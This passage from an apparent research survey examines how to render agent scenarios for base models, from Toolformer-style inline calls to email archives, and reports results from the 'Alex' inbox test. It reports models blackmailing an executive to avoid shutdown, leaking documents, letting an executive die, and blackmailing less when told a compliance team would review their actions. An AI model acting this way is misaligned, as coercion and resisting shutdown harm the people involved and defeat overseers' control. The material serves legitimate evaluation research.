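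Two of Toolformer's acknowledged limits rule out most office work. It can't use one tool's output as the input to another, because the annotation step sampled each call independently and the training data has no example of such a chain. The harness also allowed only one call per input, to prevent endless loops. On a test about facts that change over time, the best approach would be to get the date from the calendar and then ask a question about that date, which the model could not do. It also can't use a tool interactively, such as by browsing search results or rewording a failed query. An assistant that reads an email, checks a calendar and then replies needs at least the ability to chain tools.

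The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) treats Toolformer as a starting point and describes how developers have since shifted from annotating single passages to generating whole synthetic trajectories as training data. These trajectories are records of an agent's successive steps. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists collections that hold hundreds of thousands of them, including the tools' responses.

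### Other ways of writing a call into text

Before Toolformer, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) put calls into the text itself, as sums between double angle brackets inside written solutions. When the model reached the equals sign in a well-formed sum, the software overwrote the next tokens with the calculated value. The model was trained on these sums in the same way as the rest of the solution.

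*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) used a dialogue format for tool calls. The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA, Google's conversational model, on dialogue turns in which crowdworkers had looked up factual claims and corrected them. The model first drafts a reply, then generates a line that begins with either "TS", short for toolset, or "User", to mark where the line goes. A line for the toolset goes to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and the model reads what they return before generating another line.

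In one conversation, a user asked LaMDA about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne. Its draft reply claimed that she had inspired Miró, who had been active for more than fifty years before her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" twice and received two passages, neither of which supported the claim. One mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and the final reply told the user about that instead. Unlike Toolformer's bracketed calls, each LaMDA query has a speaker and a recipient. The same participant drafts the reply, sends the query and then answers the user.

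In *TALM*, Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022) fine-tuned Google's T5 models to write a task as one line of text divided by vertical bars. For example, a question about today's temperature in New York is followed by "|weather lookup region=NYC" and then "|result". The "|result" marker makes the harness call the tool and add the forecast, and the model finishes with "|output" and an answer. The team began with few demonstrations, only 150 for one set of questions. They had the model try calls on further questions, kept the attempts that led to the known correct answer, and trained on those as well. On the set with 150 demonstrations, their 220-million-parameter model with a search tool beat a 3-billion-parameter model without one. Unlike this method, Toolformer's filter needs no answer key, because it checks each call against the words that already follow it.

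That check limits what Toolformer can learn. *Querying Structured Data Through Natural Language Using Language Models* (2026) points out that Toolformer can't learn to query a database if no existing text mentions the database's contents, because there is nowhere to propose a call and test it. The same is true of an invented office, since no web page records what was in Martin's calendar and the method has nothing to compare a lookup with.

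Later work has used inline lookups more narrowly, for specific facts such as Napoleon's date of birth. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, wrote database lookups into about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small models on it from scratch. The training loss leaves out the values that the database returns, so the model learns to write the lookup without memorising the answer. With lookups, a model of 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on a test of factual accuracy in short biographies, compared with 14.0 for the same architecture trained without them and 34.0 for the much larger LLaMA2-7B. Unlike GPT-J, these models saw inline calls during pre-training. They were trained only to predict documents, so they are base models, and they show that a base model can write inline calls without post-training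 if its pre-training documents contain enough of them.

### Ines's email as an inline call

Here is Ines's request in Toolformer's style. This version adds a calendar lookup because the form was made for lookups.

```
Ines asked Martin's assistant to move today's meeting from 14:00 to
15:00. At 15:00 Martin was [Calendar("Martin, today, 15:00") → free]
free, so the assistant agreed to the change.
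[Reply("Ines", "15:00 is fine. See you then.") → sent] Ines thanked
the assistant and told the others.
```

The harness supplies the first sentence and later adds "free" and "sent" inside the brackets, closing each call. The model writes the rest. To get a base model to do this, a researcher would have to include a few annotated stories earlier in the prompt, much as the prompts for GPT-J did.

The calendar call works well because it comes at a point in the sentence where the model needs a fact to continue. The harness supplies that fact, and the model writes on from it. If the calendar had returned "busy until 16:00", the next words would probably have been different.

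The reply works less well in this format. The story says that the assistant agreed before the call appears, so it would read just as well without the call. If the model left the call out, Ines would receive no email, and the harness would have no sign of a fault, because most sentences in this format contain no call. A ReAct trace is supposed to have an action at every step, so the harness can count a missing one as a parse failure. The last sentence also invents Ines's thanks, since she hasn't answered yet. The arrow stops the model only at calls, so the model can go on to narrate what other people do.

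Toolformer's filter would probably discard the reply too, because the result "sent" hardly helps to predict the next few words, even though the point of the call is its effect on Ines. All five of Toolformer's tools return information without changing anything. Parisi and colleagues mention tools that make changes as a future use, but they tested only search and a formula solver. None of these experiments shows how well an inline call works when it changes something.

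### Lookups and dilemmas

Tool calls inside running prose suit a document that needs a date, a sum, a translation or a fact at a particular point. The surrounding text makes clear what is missing, and the result can go straight into the sentence. A scenario might use them for small needs like these, such as getting the figures right in a report.

Inline calls seem a poor choice for a dilemma. Suppose the inbox reveals that an employee is having an affair, and the model continues the story with a bracketed call that sends him a threat. In the annotated texts, someone outside the story adds the brackets to finished writing. GPT-J was told to add calls to a text, and nobody in those texts knows that the calls exist. The threat would therefore read as an annotator's addition rather than a character's decision. Its frequency might reflect how often GPT-J or another base model expects a note at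 that point in a story about blackmail. This is an inference from the form of the text. The *Toolformer*, LaMDA and TALM papers don't put a model in a dilemma of this sort or compare inline calls with labelled actions.

A writer could answer part of the objection by stating the decision in the prose. If the story first said that the assistant considered the matter and decided to threaten him, the choice would come before the opening bracket. But it would belong to a character in a third-person story, and the call would only carry out what the narrator had already reported. Writing the document as the assistant's own log would link the choice and the call more closely, since "I" would both make the choice and send the email. LaMDA's "TS" and "User" lines already link them this way, and adding similar labels to the log would make it close to a ReAct trace.

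## How is an email inbox written out as a document?

In a story with inline calls, the model can write that a decision was made without making the call that carries it out. Email avoids this problem because writing the message is the action. If a document consists of emails and the next one starts with the agent's name in the "From" line, the model only has to write that email. The harness reads the recipient and the text, then sends the message. The model needs no command format, and nobody outside the story has to add a bracket.

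### Real email in pre-training data

Some base models have been trained on real office email. The Pile, a public collection of training text from the research group EleutherAI, includes emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Federal agents gathered the emails while investigating the fraud. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) count 517,401 of them, dated from January 1998 to February 2004. GPT-J, the base model that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned into Toolformer, was trained on the Pile, including these emails.

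The Enron emails make up only 0.88 GiB of the 825 GiB in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Each pass over the data includes them twice, which brings them to 0.14% of the training text. At the paper's reported rate of tokens per byte, the emails contain about 290 million tokens, counted once, and the average email has fewer than 600.

They also kept only the body of each email and made every body a separate document, in random order. This removed each message's header and its place in the conversation. Greetings, signatures, quoted replies and forwarded messages remain, and the last two often carry "From" and "Subject" lines of their own. The Enron portion therefore gives a model examples of how office workers write to each other, but no inbox with fifteen messages in sequence.

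Other parts of the Pile are closer to that structure. A Hacker News document gives a story's title and author, followed by chains of comments with the commenters' names. A document from the Ubuntu chat logs covers a week of conversation in one channel. None of the Pile's 22 components is a mailing-list archive, though some of its web pages may come from one. Newer training sets are much larger, and developers often don't disclose what is in them, so the amount of email in a current base model's training data is usually unknown.

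### Choices in laying out the mail

The same messages can be laid out as quite different documents. Researchers have hardly tested how the details of layout affect base models, so most of what follows is inference from how such models continue text.

The "From" line shows who is speaking, as the labels do in a ReAct trace. The "To" and "Cc" lines show who will read the message, which a trace does not. Sending a warning to one executive is a different act from copying the board on it. The subject line narrows the topic, and one like "Re: Today's meeting" nearly determines what the reply will be about. Server names and message numbers would make the document look more like a raw archive, but they take up tokens and make the model likely to generate more of them.

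Mail programs usually list the newest message first. For a base model, the oldest should come first, so that the next text in the document is also the next event. Order also affects the agent's reply, since a shutdown notice just before it will probably influence it more than one ten emails earlier. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) ran a simplified blackmail inbox on post-trained models and shuffled the emails for every trial. Shuffling keeps the result from depending on a single order, but it can put a reply before the email it answers. Hryszko gives only the rates across all orders, so the size of the effect of order remains unknown.

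Replies often quote the message they answer. The quotation keeps the relevant text close and shows which email the agent is answering, which helps in a long inbox. But many mail programs put the quoted message below the new text, so a base model may finish its reply and then write the quotation too. It may misquote Ines, and every later email in the thread would carry the error. The harness can prevent this by cutting the reply at the line that introduces the quotation and pasting in the real message.

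Dates place the document in a period. Enron had no AI assistants in 2001, so an email from that year about replacing the company's AI assistant would resemble science fiction. Times of day also create deadlines. If the shutdown is at 17:00 and the last email arrived at 16:30, the agent has half an hour to act. The harness should write the "Date" line, because a model that writes its own could jump to the next morning, when it is too late to prevent the shutdown.

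An inbox that contains only emails about an affair and a shutdown has an obvious plot. Routine mail about payslips and broken lifts makes the document more like a real inbox, so Hryszko placed three critical emails among ordinary company messages. If the agent has answered some of the routine mail, its replies act as few-shot examples, and a dozen courteous replies make another courteous reply more likely. Leaving the replies out avoids this effect, but then the model has no examples of how the agent writes.

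The model infers who is writing from the agent's address. If it reads only "Alex", a base model will probably write as a human employee, because almost everyone who has sent office mail was human. A shutdown notice for Alex would then be confusing or seem to be about losing a job. "Alex (AI assistant)" makes the situation clear, but it also leads the model to draw on whatever its training data contains about AI systems that face shutdown. A researcher has to choose between the two versions, and they measure different things. If the agent writes from Martin's account, the reply is in Martin's name, and a base model may write as Martin instead of as the agent.

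The last decision is where the harness stops writing and the model begins:

| The document ends after | The model still decides |
|---|---|
| The last incoming email | Who writes next, the recipient and the text |
| "From: Alex" | The recipient, the subject and the text |
| "From: Alex" and "To: Kyle" | The subject and the text |
| A complete header | The text |

The first version constrains the model least, but many continuations will be emails from other people and contain no action by the agent. Once the harness has written "From: Alex", the agent can no longer do nothing, and if the harness also writes "To: Kyle", the agent can no longer go to someone else for help. Rates of threats from the first and last versions therefore can't be compared directly.

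### Ines's email in an archive

Here is the running example as a mail archive that ends in an open reply. The left column again shows who writes each part.

```
harness | From: Martin
        | To: Assistant
        | Date: Mon, 5 Oct 2026 17:40
        | Subject: Scheduling
        |
        | Please answer my scheduling mail from tomorrow.
        | I have no other meetings on Tuesday afternoon.
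        |
        | From: Ines
        | To: Martin
        | Cc: Assistant
        | Date: Tue, 6 Oct 2026 09:12
        | Subject: Today's meeting
        |
        | Could we move today's meeting from 14:00 to 15:00?
        | Ines
        |
        | From: Assistant
        | To: Ines
        | Date: Tue, 6 Oct 2026 09:15
        | Subject: Re: Today's meeting
        |
model   | Hi Ines,
        | 15:00 is fine. See you then.
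        | Martin's assistant
```

Martin's email replaces the system prompt. It contains the assistant's job and the one fact the assistant needs, all written as part of the correspondence, with no separate explanation of the format.

Nothing in the archive shows that the assistant is software or that it can only send email, so the model has to infer both. It might write "I have moved the meeting in Martin's calendar", which is a normal sentence in an email. The harness would send it, and Ines would believe it, although no calendar had changed. In a ReAct trace, a call to a missing calendar tool would fail visibly, but here no error appears because sending the email is a valid action even when its contents are false.

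The archive also has no natural place for the assistant's reasoning. An email shows what the assistant was willing to tell Ines, while a ReAct transcript would also include a thought before it. A researcher could have the assistant email notes to itself, as people sometimes do, or accept that the transcript records only what the assistant does.

After the signature, the most likely next line is probably "From: Ines", followed by her thanks, which would be an invented observation. A stop string that matches a new line beginning with "From:" prevents this, but it would also cut off any message the assistant tried to forward, since forwarded mail usually begins with that line. A more unusual separator between messages solves this problem but looks less like real mail.

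### An inbox listing and an email block

The second rendering shows the inbox as a mail program might display it and includes an instruction to write the reply in XML-style tags, with a named pair of tags around each field.

```
harness | You are Martin's office assistant. Martin has no other
        | meetings this afternoon. To send an email, write:
        | <email><to>name</to><body>text</body></email>
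        |
        | INBOX  Tuesday 6 October 2026
        | 1  08:31  Facilities  Lift out of service until noon
        | 2  08:50  Payroll     September payslips are ready
        | 3  09:12  Ines        Today's meeting
        |
        | Message 3: Could we move today's meeting from 14:00
        | to 15:00?
        |
        | Assistant's response:
model   | <email><to>Ines</to>
        | <body>15:00 is fine. See you then.</body></email>
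```

This version specifies more in advance. The instructions describe the one available action, and the closing tag makes a reliable stop string. The model chooses the recipient itself, and it can also write some reasoning before the block, send two emails or send none.

This format is also harder for a base model to continue because the document begins as instructions, turns into a screen from a mail program and ends in markup, a sequence few pre-training documents will have had. The model has to infer that the response follows the pattern shown several lines earlier. It could instead describe what the assistant should do, or copy the words "name" and "text" into the block. Putting one or two completed examples before the real case would reduce this risk. Researchers use such blocks with post-trained models too. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues,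 2026) gave its models email tasks in both XML and JSON to test whether the models could still act as agents after further fine-tuning.

### The inbox of an agent called Alex

The best-known scenario of this kind comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic. Alex, an AI agent with access to a company's email, learns from the inbox that an executive named Kyle Johnson is going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that Kyle is having an affair. Alex can accept the shutdown, argue against it, or threaten to reveal the affair. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with four new kinds of failure, reports that models from across the industry resorted to blackmail in the 2025 study.

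Most later work uses a version for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. According to Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, each run consists of a system message, which gives the scenario and Alex's goal, and a user message, which contains the emails. By default, the goal is to serve American interests, which conflicts with the company's new global direction. The prompt also offers Alex a private scratchpad for reasoning and describes an email tool, but no software runs the tool. The model writes its reasoning and its emails in a single response, and another model judges whether the response contains blackmail.

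The standard test puts the whole inbox in the prompt from the start, so the agent never opens a message or waits for an answer. The test is therefore already a text with one continuation, which makes it easier to adapt for a base model than a long agent task.

The Inspect version lets users change most of the story. Alex's goal can be explicit, missing, or implied only by the emails. Alex can face replacement, a restriction on its powers, or no threat. In two other scenarios, Alex can leak confidential documents or cancel a rescue from a fire in a data centre. In a small check with ten runs each, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in nine, close to the original study's 96%. GPT-4.1 did so in six, compared with 80% originally, and GPT-4o in none, compared with 15%. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in eight of ten runs with no stated goal.

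### Runs on smaller and newer models

Independent researchers used the Inspect version in 2026 to test seven post-trained models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and later extended the work to 22 models from nine developers. They ran each condition 100 times, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also varied the system prompt, telling Alex in one version not to jeopardise human safety and in another that every strategy was acceptable, including using personal information about important people. The table gives blackmail rates in percent for the seven smaller models and for some of the later ones.

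| Model | Original prompt | Safety instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 28 | 15 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 | 8 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 1 | – |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0 | – | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | – | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | – | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 | 85 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 64 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95 | 10 | – |
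| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94 | 73 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 9 | – |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72 | 74 | – |

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored 0% or 1% with every prompt they were given. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test, so its score may depend partly on how staged the inbox seemed.

Model size alone explains little of the difference in blackmail rates. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed about nine times as often as Llama 3.1 70B, and a few sentences in the prompt raised Ministral 8B's rate from 8% to 68%. The small models (Gemma, Ministral and Llama 3.1 70B) almost never blackmailed when the researchers removed either the conflict over goals or the threat of replacement from the story. DeepSeek Chat did so in 24% of runs with the threat alone.

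A model can score zero on blackmail for different reasons. Llama 3 8B became incoherent under the permissive prompt, so its score may reflect a lack of ability. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote coherent answers and never blackmailed, but it leaked documents in 49% of runs and let the executive die in 11%. Ministral mentioned the affair as possible leverage in 99% of its responses to the original prompt, according to a keyword search, but mostly sent a polite email. A base model could score zero for any of these reasons, or because it never wrote an email from Alex.

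The later runs also told Alex either that a compliance team would review its actions or that no human would. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 71% of runs when told there would be a review and in about 95% when told there would not. The model may hide misconduct from observers, or the mention of a compliance team may have served as a reminder to behave. An ordinary safety instruction reduced the rate further, to 9%.

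### The same plot in different words

Hryszko's simplified inbox shows how much a model's behavior can depend on how the inbox is written. It keeps Alex, the affair and the planned replacement, and adds a message from an employee who is uneasy about the plan. Over 200 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 acted coercively in 2.0%, Grok-4 in 5.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.5% and GPT-4o in none. These figures include sabotage and other coercion as well as blackmail, so a narrower definition doesn't explain the low rates.

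Hryszko suggests that developers had since trained the behaviour away, or that a single response puts less pressure on a model than a longer interaction. Neither explanation fits the Inspect check well, because that check also used a single response and found blackmail in nine of ten runs of Claude Opus 4 after the original study had appeared. The new text is a more likely cause. In Hryszko's version the chief executive is having the affair, and the plan to replace Alex comes from "an executive", so the secret is less obviously a way to stop the shutdown. The system prompt is also new, and nobody has tested the changes separately.

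Hryszko's main experiment changed one paragraph of the system prompt. With a neutral paragraph about the company's offices and staff, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted coercively in 41.5% of runs. The rate was 19.0% when the paragraph described Alex as a trusted colleague of 18 months, and 37.5% when it reported doubts about AI. Hryszko attributes the drop to trust, but the trusting paragraph also assured Alex that it was not being tested, and that sentence alone might have changed the model's behaviour.

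Wording can also change the form of the blackmail. An automated investigation of the Inspect version made small changes to GPT-4.1's prompt, such as removing encouragement to work independently. The model still used the affair about as often, but less directly, for example by asking an ally to apply the pressure. The built-in judges missed these cases because they counted blackmail only when an email to the victim mentioned the secret.

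### Alex's inbox for a base model

All of these rates come from post-trained models, which received the story as a system message and a user message. In an archive for a base model, an email from the IT department could introduce Alex to the staff as the company's AI assistant and describe its duties. Existing company emails could provide the goal, much as in the Inspect setting where only the emails imply it. An employee could give the instruction to process the inbox.

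The archive should then end after "From: Alex (AI assistant)" and a time shortly before five. The model would fill in the recipient, so it could write to Kyle, an ally or the board, and the judge would have to check all of those emails for threats. Post-trained models have usually had a scratchpad in this scenario. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would have to remove the scratchpad from the post-trained models' version or give the base model somewhere to reason, such as a note that Alex sends to itself.

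## Have today's base models already seen agent transcripts?

PaLM and GPT-J had to learn ReAct's labels and Toolformer's brackets from a few examples in the prompt, because little text of that kind existed when their developers trained them. Many newer base models have already seen agent transcripts, or trajectories, which record an AI agent calling tools. Developers usually add these transcripts during mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on selected data, so the result is still a base model.

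A newer model's training data may include agent transcript formats even if nobody added them deliberately. Yao's ReAct prompts and LangChain's agent code are public, so a web crawl made after 2022 can easily contain them.

### Trajectories as pre-training text

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion more tokens of agent data and related text before any post-training. This stage, which they call agentic continual pre-training, uses the ordinary next-token objective. The first 200 billion tokens came in documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and the last 100 billion in documents of up to 128,000, long enough for an extended trajectory.

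Part of this data didn't require a working agent. The researchers collected recent facts about an entity such as Paris and had a language model combine several of them into a hard question. A model then wrote a plan for answering the question, along with the first tool call. The researchers didn't run these calls, which saved the search fees. Another model judged whether each plan was likely to find the necessary facts. In an analysis, this filter removed 43.5% of the samples and raised the share of correct ones from 50% to 82%.

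The other part recycles real trajectories, including failed ones that would normally go to waste after post-training. Such a trajectory consists of steps S₁ … S_K, each a thought with a tool call, and the tools' responses R₁ … R_K. The conversion works like this:

1. For each step, a language model writes N alternatives, given everything that came before.
2. Software shuffles the alternatives together with the original step and lists them all as options.
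3. The text then states "I will choose option n", where n is the position of the original step, and gives the real response.
4. After the last step, the text adds whether the decision was correct, which depends on whether the whole trajectory succeeded.

The reply to Ines would look roughly like this in that form:

```
Ines wants to move today's meeting from 14:00 to 15:00.
Option 1: I should know the reason first. Reply[Ines: Why?]
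Option 2: Martin is free then. Reply[Ines: 15:00 is fine.]
Option 3: This can wait until tomorrow. Finish[]
I will choose option 2.
Reply sent.
My decision is Correct.
```

To measure the effect, Su and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen base model and their own version on the same three mixtures of conversations and agent demonstrations. Their version scored 4.5 to 14.3 points higher on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, and 1.0 to 5.8 points higher on GAIA, a test for general assistants. The average across several benchmarks rose by 8.0 points over a run of 315 billion tokens, with 3.8 of those points coming in the first 15 billion. Adding the option lists had mixed results in a smaller experiment, raising the score on the Chinese version of BrowseComp by 3.1 points, leaving the English score unchanged and lowering the GAIA score by 2.9. These scores show that agent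 text prepares a model for post-training, but because they all come from fine-tuned models, we can't tell from them how the bare base model would behave in an office scenario.

*Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a 1.96-billion-parameter model from Tencent whose developers planned for agent data from the start. Trajectories make up 200 billion of its 10.84 trillion pre-training tokens, which is less than 2%, but about 60% of the last of four stages. Of those 200 billion tokens, 70 billion cover code, 60 billion cover online research, and the rest cover mathematics, structured reasoning and general tool use. For the tool-use data, software walked at random through a graph of thousands of tools to get a plausible sequence of calls, and two language models then played a user and an assistant in a conversation that needed those calls. The team checked that the JSON and XML in each call were valid and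 that the tools existed. It also recorded coding agents in several harnesses so that the model would not depend on one.

Some of these methods also train the model to predict tool responses. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of the loss when they trained their small models, but the objective that Su and colleagues give covers every token, including the tools' responses. Youtu-LLM's code data also includes exercises in predicting what a program will return. A base model with this training should be good at inventing a convincing observation, so anyone staging a scenario has even more reason to use a stop string in the harness.

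The training text also makes the base model a weaker baseline. Instruction-following language models wrote much of it, and some of the recycled trajectories come directly from another model's post-training. If such a base model declines to blackmail Kyle, it may be imitating a post-trained assistant whose outputs appear thousands of times in its training text.

### What the developers of base models disclose

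Most "base" releases have been trained on some instruction data (requests paired with good answers), according to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's account of its 400-billion-parameter model. Arcee therefore released two base models from a single training run. The table compares them with other recent releases whose documentation covers the question.

| Base model | What its developers report |
|---|---|
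| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | 10 trillion tokens, no instruction data, no instruction formatting |
| Trinity-Large-Base | The full 17 trillion tokens, including mid-training, but no instruction tuning |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Base | Synthetic instruction data in pre-training |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn | The same model without the synthetic instruction data |
| Olmo 3 Base | Instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, with the chat template removed |
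| Laguna M.1 and XS.2 | New tokens for chats and tool calls from mid-training on |
| AgentFounder-30B-Base (Su and colleagues) | About 300 billion tokens of agent data and related text |
| Youtu-LLM | 200 billion tokens of trajectories |

A base model described as having no instruction tuning may still have seen instructions during pre-training. Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-Base* says the checkpoint was taken before any instruction tuning, which is a later stage of training, but it lists only TrueBase as having no instruction data in pre-training. VentureBeat reports that developers typically introduce such data in the second and third phases of pre-training, which TrueBase skips. Even TrueBase may have seen AI-written text, since the data for the full run included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, much of it rephrased material.

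The two Seed-OSS models suit a controlled comparison better than the Trinity pair. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* says the company published both because synthetic instruction data may affect research on post-training. A researcher can give both models the same inbox and attribute a clear difference in their output to that data. The Trinity models also differ by 7 trillion training tokens and by the gradual lowering of the learning rate at the end of training, so a difference in their output would be harder to explain. Neither pair isolates the effect of agent trajectories, which are separate from instruction data.

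Developers have a reason to keep mixing in such data because it tends to improve benchmark scores. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of models, the average base-model score was 50.7 with instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training and 48.8 without them. ByteDance also saw improvements on most benchmarks. Base models trained without any instruction data will probably remain the exception, and they will tend to look weaker than they would have with it.

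### One prompt, two different tests

A ReAct trace tests whether GPT-J can pick up a notation from a couple of examples. With a base model that has trained on agent trajectories, the same trace mostly tests what the model has learned to predict about agents. If neither model blackmails anyone, GPT-J may simply have failed to follow the format. The newer model may have followed it perfectly, but its training trajectories were about research, code and everyday tools, so the familiar labels make another diligent agent the most likely continuation.

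Given an email archive, the newer model would draw on different training text, mainly correspondence between people. So it makes sense to run a scenario on such a model in two formats, one that resembles an agent transcript and one that doesn't. If the blackmail rate differs greatly between them, the format explains part of the result, and neither rate can be taken to represent the model's behaviour in general.

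A model that already knows how tool calls work needs fewer few-shot examples, or none, which makes it less of a problem to choose what those examples should show. But knowledge of one notation may not carry over to another. *Olmo 3* reports that all the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked into the model's mid-training data, yet training on them did not raise the score. It cites the developers of another model, Marin, who had seen the same thing and explained that the leaked copies were in a different format from the test. If that is right, a base model could have read many JSON calls and still have trouble with "Reply[Ines: 15:00 is fine.]".

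### How to check what a model has seen

Documentation often doesn't cover this, so an experimenter may have to test the model directly. The simplest check is to give it ordinary documents, such as a news article or half an email, and count how often it produces unprompted chat markers. Software that turns tokens back into text often omits these markers, so the experimenter should inspect the tokens themselves.

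Chat formatting in mid-training data can strongly affect a model's later output. *Olmo 3* reports short mid-training experiments on three versions of instruction data. When the data included special chat tokens, the model consistently generated them afterwards, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. With a template written in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the scoring software failing to extract the answers, not to a loss of arithmetic ability. The team removed the template and tokens from the final data and separated the parts with line breaks.

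The marker check would therefore probably find no sign of exposure in the final Olmo 3 base model, even though the model has read a large amount of instruction data. A negative result is thus weak evidence that a model hasn't seen such data, though a positive one is good evidence that it has. A marker can also be in a model's vocabulary before the model has trained on it. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the chat and tool-call tokens were in the vocabulary from the beginning but kept their random starting values until mid-training, so they had no learned meaning before that stage. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that Nemotron-LD-8B-Base, a base model that generates text by diffusion, couldn't read the markers in a chat template. It could not tell where the user's turn ended, so it wrote out the role labels as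 plain words and repeated them. The researchers used a raw prompt for their main results, because the model's low score with the template came from its inability to read the format and not from a lack of ability at the task.

A second possibility, which is a proposal, is to measure how well the model predicts the rendering. Toolformer's filter already used loss to judge single calls. A low loss on a whole trace proves little, though, because a stronger model predicts almost everything better. The experimenter could instead compare the usual label with an odd one that would serve equally well, such as "Observation:" and "Report:" after an action. For a model m, the advantage of the usual label is

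A(m) = log P("Observation:" | trace, m) − log P("Report:" | trace, m)

Some of this advantage has nothing to do with agents, since the two words differ in how common they are. Subtracting the figure for a model from before ReAct, such as GPT-J, removes much of that:

familiarity = A(new model) − A(GPT-J)

In a hypothetical example where the advantage is 7 for the new model and 3 for GPT-J, the difference is 4, so the new model favours the usual label about 55 times as strongly as GPT-J does (e⁴ ≈ 55). The trace must not contain an earlier "Observation:", or both models will copy it. The method can't distinguish a model trained on transcripts from one trained only on tutorials about them.

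In a related measurement, Su and colleagues compared the loss of models given the same fine-tuning on conversations and agent demonstrations. The loss was 0.8656 for the original Qwen base model and 0.7953 for the one with the most agentic pre-training, which means the typical probability of a correct token was about 42% for the first and 45% for the second. This suggests that the material was more familiar to the second model, but they measured the loss during fine-tuning, not on the untouched base models.

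The experimenter could also start a tool call and let the model finish it. This too is a proposal. Closing the brackets correctly isn't enough, because any model that has read code can write valid JSON. A more telling prompt uses a tool from a published harness, for example:

```
{"name": "str_replace_editor", "arguments": {
```

This file-editing tool appears in Youtu-LLM's trajectories. If a model supplies the tool's real argument names without being told them, it has probably read transcripts or code from a harness that uses it. If the model is allowed to continue past the call's closing bracket and writes a plausible result, then another thought and another call, it has probably learned the whole loop of thought, call and result.

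### Exposure to the scenario itself

A base model may also have read about the exact scenario a researcher is testing it on. The blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, its code is available, and later papers describe the plot. A model trained after that might continue Alex's inbox with a threat like the one in the published story, or drift into a discussion of AI safety tests, partly because it has read this material.

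*Alignment Pretraining* provides the closest evidence. It trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems behaving well in such situations, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Text about AI systems behaving badly had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on questions whose scenarios the added documents covered and leaving it at 40% on other questions.

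We would expect that pattern if models learn how a particular scenario tends to end. But the training set had nearly 2,800 documents on average about each covered question, and the models only had to pick one of two options. A famous scenario might get as many articles, but they would make up a much smaller share of a current developer's training set, which is far larger.

Recognition could also have the opposite effect. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained copies of a pre-trained model the size of o4-mini on the same kinds of document, then gave them reasoning post-training without safety training. The expected differences appeared on the multiple-choice questions but mostly vanished in more realistic chat and agent tests. On an adapted version of the blackmail scenario, both copies behaved better than a model trained on neither kind of document, even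 the copy whose added documents were all about AI systems that misbehave. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient, and says that future work should check whether they made the models more aware of being tested. All of these results come after post-training, so the base models might have behaved differently.

The cleanest safeguard is a base model whose training data predates the scenario. *Olmo 3*, for instance, gives 3 June 2025 as the end date of one of its web crawls, so that crawl can't contain anything first published later. With a newer model, a researcher can enter the opening lines of the published inbox, without the names, and see whether the model supplies "Kyle" or the affair. Writing a new company, new characters and a different secret also helps. The researcher needs several such rewrites to see whether the published version stands out from the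 normal spread, because Hryszko's inbox shows how far the rate can move when only the details change.

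## Does a base model keep a long agent transcript coherent?

A base model that has seen many tool calls may easily write one correct step, but an agent may have to write dozens, and each has to fit the format, the task and everything that has happened so far. Mistakes also stay in the transcript, and the model continues from them on later turns. Researchers have rarely run base models as agents over many turns, so the direct evidence comes from a few experiments.

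### GPT-4-Base in a wargame

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, with the same model playing all eight nations in each game. They tested four post-trained models and OpenAI's base model GPT-4-Base, and ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios. One scenario opened with an invasion, another with a cyberattack, and the neutral one with no incident, although some of the nations had conflicting goals.

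Each day's prompt contained a briefing on the nations, the events so far and a list of 27 actions, from waiting to a full nuclear attack. The model had to answer in JSON, with up to 250 words of private reasoning followed by a list of up to three actions plus any number of messages. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences of all the nations' actions, and the harness added the summary to the next day's prompt.

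Some of GPT-4-Base's answers made sense. After the cyberattack, for example, it reasoned that Green's denial was convincing, and then, as Purple, told Blue not to worry. Rivera and colleagues also print several answers that are much stranger:

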